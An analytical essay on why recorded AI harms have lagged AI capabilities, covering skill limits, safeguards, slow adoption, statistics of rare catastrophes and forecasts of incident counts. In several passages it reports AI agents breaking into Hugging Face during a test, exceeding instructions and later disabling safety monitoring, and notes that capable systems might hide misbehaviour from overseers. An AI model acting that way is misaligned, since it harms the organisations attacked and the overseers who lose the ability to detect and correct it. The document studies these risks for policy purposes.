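Wider access raises the number of successful thefts by only about a tenth, because 900 of the 1,000 would-be thieves are beginners and just 0.2% of them manage the attack. The main limit on thefts is now lack of skill rather than lack of access. When the new version removes that limit, thefts rise ninefold, although access and motive haven't changed. The new version would have made no difference while only professionals had access, because they didn't need the help.

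Not every kind of harm has a single limit like this. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built numerical models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage through a mix of more attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and more damage per attack. None of these four factors dominated. If that is right, AI-enabled cybercrime should grow as AI improves, rather than only after one particular obstacle is removed.

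The estimates came from experts and from language models imitating experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. Even so, their disagreement means that one of the most important links is among the least understood.

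### Tests are cleaner than the world

A model may do well in a test and badly at the job the test is supposed to represent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the example of GPT-4 in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models are good at. A high score is therefore weak evidence that they can do a lawyer's work.

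Small weaknesses also add up over a long task. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives two estimates of the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack gets through every phase. Multiplying estimates for the separate phases gives 8.4%, while results from a simulated network give 60%. The paper doesn't resolve this sevenfold difference, but a much smaller difference at each phase could produce it. If an attack had seven phases, a 70% chance of success at each would give 8% overall, and a 93% chance would give 60%.

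Unreliability holds some users back more than others. A criminal who attacks 1,000 firms and fails 95% of the time still has 50 victims, but a hospital can't use a system that fails even 5% of the time. In a recent paper, Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Separate measurements would help show which uses are close to practical.

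In biology and chemistry, nobody knows whether the tests overstate or understate the risk, or by how much. Bengio and colleagues note that the tests generally examine one AI tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several, so the tests could understate the risk. Experiments that compare people with and without AI are more informative, but *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds few that concern harmful tasks, and criticises those for small samples and missing control groups.

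This explanation has become weaker for hacking. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used their skills on real servers. According to CSIS, cyber harm has arrived before other kinds because the whole operation can take place online and because developers can easily check whether code works, which makes coding a convenient skill to train. A hacking test therefore resembles a real attack much more closely than a biology exam resembles laboratory work.

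### Few people want to cause mass harm

Almost any adult can get a car and drive it into a crowd, but very few do. This suggests that mass murder is rare more from lack of motive than lack of means. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the risk of such attacks.

Even people who want to kill on a large scale may lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sometimes a person has both the motive and the skill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

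Skill may be rare among people who want to cause mass harm because it takes years of study and steady work to acquire, and those who have it usually have more to lose. AI could supply some of that skill without the years of study. Suppose 100 people want to start an epidemic and only one is competent. AI that made ten of them competent would increase the danger tenfold, even if the number of people who wanted to start one stayed the same.

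The idea that harm lags behind capability because few people want to cause it fits the incident records fairly well, since many people want to steal money and fraud makes up a large share of the entries. But it can't explain why malfunctions have done little damage, because an AI agent can break into a company during a test without anybody wishing the company harm.

### Materials, laboratories and audiences

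A model can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't supply the uranium or the centrifuges. Of the dangers it examines, CSIS considers nuclear weapons the hardest to bring about for this reason. Biological attacks also require materials, specialised equipment and hands-on experience, as Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 follow-up from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Propaganda also needs an audience that trusts its source.

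Organisations add their own requirements for using AI. The US Defense Department requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to CSIS. Such a rule can slow the adoption of AI in weapons, but it is a weak barrier if a person approves every suggestion within seconds.

Fraud, fake images and hacking were the first harms to appear, and they need little more than a computer, which supports this explanation. But fraud also pays, so a scarcity of people who want to cause mass harm would produce much the same order. Digital sabotage is a better test because wiping a hospital's records needs no laboratory and earns no money unless the attacker demands a ransom. If physical steps are the main thing preventing mass harm, this kind of sabotage should spread as AI gets better at hacking, but it should stay rare if the main thing is a lack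 of motive.

Physical barriers also stop some people more than others. CSIS cites research by David Allison and Stephen Herzog suggesting that AI could help states that already have scientists, factories or civilian nuclear plants, for example by assisting with equipment design or the transfer of specialised knowledge. These states may lack the things that AI can provide.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society takes decades to put a powerful technology to full use. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs. Accidents should be slow to appear too, because an AI system can't injure patients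 in a hospital that doesn't use it.

Adoption is slowest where errors can do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrates this with a tool that Epic, a medical-records company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This predicted sepsis very well in old records, but a warning is of little use once the doctor has started treatment.

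Narayanan and Kapoor think mistakes like this are hard to find in complex models, which gives careful institutions a reason to avoid such models. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Still, the sepsis case is an imperfect example of caution, because the tool's failures came to light only after hospitals had started using it.

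The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. The group concedes that there is still no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but says doctors have bypassed their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a use that no hospital committee had to approve. It also mentions the update that led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" in front of a huge audience.

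Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that people can have access to an AI product without using it much. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for routine work such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% in 2023.

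The surveys of doctors asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference between 76% and 12%. Both surveys are too old to describe 2026. Harm depends on whether anyone checks the AI's answer before acting on it. A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion can ignore a bad one, so even widespread use of this kind might cause few injuries.

The agent break-ins of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not while companies develop it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust them. On this point, the attack supports critics such as the AI Futures Project, which had named AI companies among the adopters that matter most because they face little regulation and start using their newest models immediately.

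Slow adoption also does little to restrain attackers. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) revived the dispute over whether AI is a normal technology. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. They said their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said more broadly that bottlenecks will spread both good and bad effects over decades. His statement therefore applies better to accidents in ordinary workplaces than to crime.

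*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less about the near future than their titles suggest. In a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), both sides accept that adoption will be fairly gradual until AI can do virtually everything that top human experts can. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They disagree about how soon AI will become as capable as top experts and whether outside obstacles would still slow it down.

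Older technologies also took years to cause their first disasters. Goedecke notes in *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* that the first railway accident with mass casualties came 17 years after the first public passenger locomotive entered service, and the first such airline accident came 11 years after the first passenger flight. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the same delays would end in 2039 and 2033. Two examples are too few to support a forecast, especially as ChatGPT gained users far faster than railways gained passengers, but they show that a few early years without a disaster are normal.

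### Safeguards and restricted access

Safeguards clearly prevent some harm, because harm has surged when a company loosened them. For example, people began using Grok to make fake sexual images in large numbers after an update allowed it. Many people wanted the images and making them took no skill, so the restriction had been the main obstacle for Grok's users.

Switching off safeguards made much less difference in the laboratory trial with novices, where AI had no significant effect on how many people finished the core tasks. Something other than safeguards limited what those novices could do with those models.

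Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model's refusals can ever stop most misuse, because the model has no information about how its answers will be used. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password might ask one model to summarise the employee's public profiles and another to write a friendly email. Neither request is suspicious by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on defences against the attack itself, such as email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and staff training, which worked against fraudsters before chatbots existed.

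Restricting access may also delay harm only briefly. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They warn that if one breakthrough makes capable models cheap to train, a society that relies on restrictions alone will suffer more damage, which would be a larger version of the jump in the payroll example.

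If restrictions cause a delay of only months, they can't explain a lag that has lasted for years. Meta's Llama 3.1, which roughly matched the original GPT-4 on many tests, has been free to download since July 2024, and no wave of catastrophic attacks followed. For models at that level, at least, something other than restrictions was the main limit on harm. The models that companies restricted in 2026 are much more capable, so making them free to download could have a different result.

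### Warnings that prevent the harm

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. The usual example is the Y2K bug. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control, and organisations repaired or replaced their software. The US Commerce Department estimated that this cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. When 2000 arrived, there were few serious problems.

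The Y2K bug did cause harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. It is less clear that all the spending on repairs was necessary. The economist John Quiggin has pointed out that countries and small businesses that did far less to prepare also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those places relied less on old software and benefited from fixes that international suppliers had already made.

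The Y2K dispute shows that we can check whether a warning prevented harm by comparing those who acted on it with those who didn't. Similar comparisons are possible for AI. After the warning about two critical web flaws in October 2026, some website owners installed the updates immediately and others delayed. If attackers later broke into the slow group's sites far more often, the warning prevented harm. If attackers left both groups alone, it probably made little difference.

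The comparison is much harder for a warning about human extinction, because we can't observe a world in which people ignored it. A campaigner can always say that the warning worked, and a sceptic can always reply that nothing was going to happen. To deserve credit, the campaigner should at least name the action people took and show how it would have blocked a particular path to harm.

### Were the forecasts simply too high?

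In the other explanations, something is limiting harm. A simpler possibility is that the harm would be smaller than people predicted even without such limits.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. They add that the expected manipulation of elections didn't happen, while AI companions and delusions linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers. This suggests that forecasters can get the kind of harm wrong as well as overestimate the amount.

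One forecast doesn't establish a general bias, but the forecasting studies described earlier also suggest one. Experts underestimated how quickly AI would pass difficult tests, and virologists overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. People who make both mistakes will underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate the harm each new capability will cause.

Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to think forecasts of catastrophic misbehaviour by AI are too high. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, which ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They argue that its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. Events in 2026 partly support this, since developers added new controls after agents exceeded their instructions in tests. But by then the agents had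 already broken into other organisations' systems, and some later disabled safety alerts during ordinary work. The argument also assumes that a system which behaves well in minor jobs will behave well in major ones.

This explanation overlaps with the others, since a forecast may be too high because the forecaster ignored a step between capability and harm. But if physical barriers or safeguards have delayed the harm, it should arrive once they weaken, whereas if the forecast was too high for some other reason, the harm shouldn't arrive even then.

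### What each explanation predicts next

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are cleaner than the world | Harm rises as AI becomes reliable at long, messy tasks, even if test scores have stopped rising | AI works as well in practice as in tests, but harm stays low |
| Few people want to cause mass harm | Attempts at mass harm stay rare after capable unrestricted models spread | Such attempts multiply soon after a release |
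| Physical and organisational steps remain | Digital sabotage grows long before biological attacks do | Digital sabotage stays rare although AI makes it easy |
| Adoption is slow | Accidents rise industry by industry, as hospitals, courts and power companies start to rely on AI | Heavy use in risky settings brings few accidents |
| Safeguards and restricted access work | Harm rises when equally capable unrestricted models spread | Such models spread and harm doesn't change |
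| Ordinary defences hold | Harm rises first in poorly defended places, such as schools and small public agencies | Well-defended organisations suffer just as much |
| Warnings prompt action | People who ignored a warning suffer more than those who acted | Both groups fare equally well |
| Forecasts were too high | Harm stays below the forecasts even after the other limits weaken | Harm reaches the forecast level, but late |

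The explanation can differ from one harm to another. Safeguards mattered a great deal for Grok's fake images, while the physical steps needed to build a weapon probably matter most for nuclear weapons.

The release of a highly capable open-weight model would be the most useful single test, but its results would need careful interpretation. If cybercrime rose by 30% in the following year, some of that rise might have happened anyway, and some might come from better reporting. Researchers could compare crimes that require the model's new capabilities with crimes that don't, such as card theft. If only the first kind rose, access to the model would be a much more likely cause.

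If nothing happened, safeguards would look less important, but several other explanations in the table would still fit. Defenders can download the same model and use it to repair their systems, which could hide how much it helps attackers. The model might also match the restricted ones in general ability but be worse at the one skill that a particular attack requires. Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend putting numbers on such predictions in advance, so that a forecast of tenfold damage can be shown to be wrong if the yearly figures don't move. They also acknowledge that there is very little data on harm directly linked to AI, and without it even a precise prediction is hard to check.

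## What does the absence of a catastrophe so far show?

In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI has not caused any known event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. This shows that such catastrophes don't happen every year or two, but it hardly helps to tell whether the yearly chance is 10% or 0.1%, because four years is a short time and the most capable systems have existed for only part of it.

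### Estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the chance of an event that has not happened yet. After n trials without the event, the 95% upper limit on its chance per trial is about 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) illustrates the rule with proofreading. If you read 20 pages and find no typos, the chance that a page contains a typo is probably below 3/20, or 15%. After 200 clean pages, the limit falls to 1.5%.

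Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths in new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 50 such operations without a death can say only that the risk of death is probably below 6%.

For catastrophes, it is easier to use a rate per year. If they happen at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is:

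e^(−λT)

If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which equals 5% when λT is about 3. With T = 4, the 95% upper limit on λ is therefore about 3/4 a year, which means a 53% chance of at least one catastrophe in any given year. The record alone rules out only rates higher than that. The highest average forecast in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues was 21.5% for the whole period to late 2030, so four years without a catastrophe fall far short of refuting it.

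The limit is an upper bound, and treating it as an estimate of the risk can lead to large errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule overstates the risk by more when people combine risks. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI catastrophe and none has happened in four years. The limit for each kind is 0.75 a year, and adding the ten limits gives 7.5 catastrophes a year. But there has been no catastrophe of any kind, so the limit for all ten together is also 0.75 a year.

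To estimate the risk, a forecaster has to start with some belief about it and then adjust that belief. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that different neutral starting beliefs can give conflicting answers. A forecaster who starts by treating every yearly probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely will estimate a yearly risk of 17% after four quiet years. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 10%. Neither figure reflects any knowledge of AI. The paper recommends using all the available information from the start, which here would include capability tests and the obstacles an attacker faces.

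### Comparing two views of the risk

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 0.9^4, or 66%, if the first forecaster is right, and 0.999^4, or 99.6%, if the second is. Four such years therefore favour the second forecaster by a factor of 99.6/66, or about 1.5. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the second a 60% chance. It would take about 29 years without a catastrophe to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1.

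This comparison assumes that the danger has been constant since 2022. If the danger began recently or is growing, the years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence.

| View of the danger | Chance of four quiet years | Factor by which they favour the 0.1% view | Chance of a catastrophe in year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | 99.6% | – | 0.1% |
| 10% every year | 66% | 1.5 | 10% |
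| None for three years, then 10% a year | 90% | 1.1 | 10% |
| Triples every year, reaching 10% in year four | 86% | 1.2 | 30% |

The last row is the most worrying because the absence of a catastrophe so far gives almost no reason to trust a forecaster who expects a 0.1% chance of catastrophe next year over one who expects 30%.

Growth in AI use has a similar effect. If the danger depends on how many times people run AI agents, and next year brings as many runs as the past four years combined, the 95% limit for next year is three catastrophes rather than 0.75.

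### Why average losses mislead

Incident databases record many smaller harms, but their average size is not a reliable guide to future harm if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events cause most of the damage. Averages are more reliable for quantities such as height, because one very tall person barely changes the average of a thousand people. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) cites Lewis Fry Richardson's finding that 2% of wars had caused almost 80% of the deaths in war. According to the paper, even such percentages can be badly biased, since past wars are only a sample of those that could happen.

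Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked for heavy tails in cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. With the help of a language model, they found more than 150 events that had each hit at least two organisations, and four larger ones that they class as catastrophes. They measured each event by its number of victims because insurance payments don't measure the full economic loss. The sizes were consistent with a power law. In the best fit, events ten times as large were about 5.5 times rarer, whatever the starting size.

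Events that are ten times as large but only 5.5 times as rare do more damage in total. If financial losses followed the same pattern, a period with 1,000 losses of $1 million might look like this:

| Loss per event | Events | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | $1.0bn |
| $10 million | 182 | $1.8bn |
| $100 million | 33 | $3.3bn |
| $1 billion | 6 | $6.0bn |
| $10 billion | 1 | $10.0bn |

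The largest event causes 45% of the damage. The average loss is $18 million, but it would be $10 million without that event. An insurer that set its prices after a period without that event would collect only a little over half of what it needed, and could not detect the mistake from its records.

Henderson and colleagues extended their curve to events nobody has seen. They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the 2023 attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software would happen about every 206 years and cost perhaps $200 billion. The 206-year figure is very rough, since repeating the calculation on resampled data gave results with a standard deviation of 621 years. Two other curves, in which huge events are rarer, fitted the data about as well.

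The estimate could also be too low. The curve implies about one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but there were nine between 1998 and 2026 if MOVEit cost $1 billion. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the years before 2005, when most of the losses occurred, and to the weak relationship between an event's number of victims and its cost.

The problem is worse for deaths. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) estimates that the true average death toll of conflicts that killed more than 10,000 people is three to four times the average in the historical record. About 96% of those conflicts killed fewer people than that estimated average. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) finds that pandemic deaths follow a distribution whose average is apparently infinite. A pandemic can't kill more people than exist, but the result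 means that the average of past pandemics is a useless guide to future ones. The finding held when Cirillo and Taleb repeatedly dropped up to seven events at random, sometimes including the Spanish flu.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for AI. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes, so insurers have to rely on comparisons such as cloud outages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that its index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of AI grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. But the largest individual losses seemed to be growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI-generated claims that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. The AI insurer that produced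 this analysis has an interest in selling cover, and it considers the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Still, the worst losses from AI could grow even as everyday use becomes safer.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

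Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have pointed out that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio. A bigger problem is that small and large accidents can have different causes. Preventing slips and cuts doesn't stop a tower from overflowing with flammable liquid, which led to the explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from such disasters.

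Aviation makes better use of small events. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report such mistakes. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can't predict the number of crashes, but a single report can reveal a hazard before it kills people.

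For AI, it therefore matters whether a small incident shares a cause with the catastrophe people fear. The break-in at Hugging Face may share a cause with a serious loss of control, because a more capable agent that exceeded its instructions in the same way could do much more damage.

Finding the shared cause may be harder for AI than for aircraft. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Their online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, compares AI developers with the NASA engineers who investigated the Apollo 1 fire. The engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the fire to its probable causes, including a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour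 is rare, without learning exactly what went wrong.

This contrast is slightly overstated, because OpenAI partly traced its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack to their training. But it had no such explanation for the agents that later disabled safety monitoring.

### Would a catastrophe come with a warning?

Many people expect AI disasters to get worse in steps. An agent might delete a company's files, a later one might shut down a hospital network, and eventually an accident would be bad enough to make governments act but small enough to survive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this as a common prediction of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. If that prediction is right, the lack of even a medium-sized disaster so far is reassuring, because several smaller disasters should come before the worst one.

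Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that harm would grow gradually as AI approaches superintelligence. They write that an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. In their view, a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop, so any earlier disaster would have to come from a much weaker system. People could easily draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to start an epidemic, for example, AI companies might argue that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next one.

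They also doubt that people would respond well to a clear warning. COVID drew the world's attention to pandemics, and some scientists suspected a laboratory leak, but governments didn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

Other disasters did change policy. In the early 1960s, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked. But a senator had already spent years preparing a drug bill, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to prepare before the shock comes. In August 2025, they called the response to existing warnings "a collective shrug". That is no longer a fair description, since the break-ins of 2026 led to outside investigations, a state lawsuit and new disclosure policies, although developers also kept releasing more capable models.

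Some people who predict a catastrophe argue that superintelligence would arrive without warning. If so, a quiet period isn't evidence for or against their prediction.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes a position between the two. He thinks warnings are quite possible and would prefer them to come early, while there is time to act on them. But he gives reasons to expect fewer warnings as AI becomes more capable, even if it hasn't become safer. A system that understands its situation better may recognise when people would catch it misbehaving. A fall in recorded misbehaviour could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that their systems had learned to hide it.

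Even a warning that everybody understands might not slow a race between developers. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe hurts the leader and the follower equally, so its severity doesn't affect how a developer compares being first with being second. If each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's, a warning may even make both hurry. These results depend on the assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that developers don't pay for the damage they cause. According to the paper, a warning would work if it led governments to make them pay.

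### Does survival hide the risk?

If AI had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical records therefore underestimate the risk of events that can cause extinction. If 1,000 planets each had a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and each eruption had a 90% chance of killing everyone, then on average 500 planets would have an eruption and 50 of those would have survivors. People would remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9%, would have a record of an eruption. The true risk of an eruption, 50%, is about 5.5 times as high.

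Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation starts with a known risk, whereas real survivors have to estimate an unknown one. Their survival is evidence that the risk is low, because dangerous planets are less likely to have survivors. He argues that this cancels out the underestimate. He then imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from safety. Only the Martian could have seen everyone on Earth die, but the Martian and the survivors know the same history, so they should estimate the same risk.

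Thomas has the better argument, although it relies on a disputed view of how to reason about one's own place in the world. The dispute makes little practical difference for AI, because most of the catastrophes people fear would leave plenty of survivors to record them. For extinction itself, four years of survival are no evidence if Ćirković and colleagues are right, and favour a 0.1% yearly risk over 10% by a factor of only 1.5 if Thomas is right. A long record is much stronger evidence. Thomas cites a calculation in which 200,000 years of human survival favour a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million over one in 14,000 by a factor of a million. But that record concerns natural dangers such as asteroids, since AI did not exist for nearly all of it.

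### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before the record of AI harm becomes informative. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious damage.

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. The rule prevents an average of $5 billion in damage a year if the yearly chance is 10%, but only $50 million if it is 0.1%. It is worth its cost only if the chance is above 2%, and we can't tell whether it is from four years without a catastrophe.

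People who want evidence of harm before regulation can use the same arithmetic. If we can't tell from the record whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%, the case for the rule depends on someone's prior belief, and experts' views range from near-certain doom to almost no risk. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. A government that acted on one alarming guess would have no principled way to reject the next. It could also easily target the wrong danger, since forecasters have been poor at predicting which harms would appear. Bad rules are hard to remove once large companies have adapted to them and smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Rules can also delay a medicine or security tool, and no incident database will record the harm caused by that delay.

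This is a strong argument against expensive, permanent rules that only theory supports. It is a weaker argument for waiting until people get hurt, because a laboratory trial with novices can reveal a danger without an epidemic. It also gives little reason to put off cheap precautions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically, governments will have much less time to adapt, and recommends that they prepare emergency plans. Such plans cost little if nobody needs them. For more expensive measures, those who want evidence first should say what evidence would be enough. If they would accept only a catastrophe as evidence, the measures will come too late to prevent it.

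## Will recorded incidents rise sharply in the next few years?

The number of recorded AI incidents will probably keep growing by about half each year, as it did in 2024 and 2025. Harmful events will probably become more common too, because people are using AI much more, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how fast they will increase. Severe harm, such as many deaths or billions of dollars in losses, is much harder to forecast. It could fall while minor incidents multiply, or jump after years in which the counts barely changed.

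### Up to eleven times as many by 2030

In January 2026 a team from a forecasting hackathon released a statistical model of the AI Incident Database. The model predicts that by 2030 the database will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year. Six to 11 times the 362 incidents that Stanford's AI Index reported for 2025 would be about 2,200 to 4,000.

The team used incident counts from the 1990s to 2025. The latest year was incomplete, so they scaled it up using the typical monthly pattern of reports. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for predicting counts of events, in which the expected count grows by a constant percentage each year. Recorded incidents started rising faster around 2021, so the team let the growth rate change at that point. In outline, the equation is:

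log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Until 2021 the last term is zero and the yearly multiplier is e^b. After that the multiplier is e^(b + c). The team gave recent years extra weight when fitting the model and ran the forecast many times with slightly different assumptions to get a range of outcomes.

To test the method, they withheld the counts for 2022 to 2024, predicted them from earlier years and compared the results with a simple rule that extends the recent average. The model didn't beat the rule every year, but it predicted 2024, when incidents surged, much better than the rule did. This is a weak test, because a flat average can't predict a surge. A rule that repeats the previous year's growth rate would have been harder to beat. The team also used the errors from these three years to set the width of its range, so no years were left to check whether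 the range is right.

The predicted sixfold to elevenfold rise over five years requires growth of 43% to 62% a year. The database's count grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, and five more years at 55% would make it nine times as large. The model therefore predicts that the count will keep growing at about its recent rate.

The best reason to doubt the forecast is that the trend depends on AI adoption and on who compiles the reports, both of which can change. The team assumed that incidents would keep growing indefinitely, although they expect growth to level off once most people who want AI have it. They also noted that one person had compiled half of the reports. Their method also treats incidents as independent, but they aren't when an editor searches one country's newspapers and adds 15 entries.

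Trends also differ by type of incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reports about self-driving cars rose and fell in cycles, while reports about deepfakes rose to a higher level and stayed there. The hackathon model projects that misinformation will be among the three fastest-growing categories, but Booth's analysis for 2025 found that incidents of AI-generated misinformation had fallen. Forecasting incidents is established practice in other safety-critical fields, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), but analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

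### The forecast's first year

If the model is right, the database should list roughly 520 to 590 incidents for 2026, counted with the same delay after year-end as Stanford's count for 2025.

The AI Incident Database is growing at least that fast. Its entry numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 and at least 1836 by 27 November, judging by its *Large language model developers* page. That is at least 218 new entries in 119 days, or 1.8 a day. From August to October 2025, Atherton and other contributors added 101 entries, or 1.1 a day. The rate rose by two thirds in a year, slightly more than the model implies.

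But many of the new entries describe old events. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, only 91 (61%) concerned events from that year. If the same share applied to the 475 entries added between February and 27 November, about 290 would describe events from 2026. The year's total could then be close to the 346 that Cybernews found for 2025, with almost no growth. The true share is probably higher, because the May to July batch contained unusually many old cases from Kosovo and old robotaxi accidents. The next AI Index, due in 2027, should allow a fairer comparison.

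A narrower record has grown much faster. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did, lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 200, or 2.5 times the 2025 total. The count nearly tripled from 2024 to 2025, so its growth rate is falling, as usually happens when a count starts near zero.

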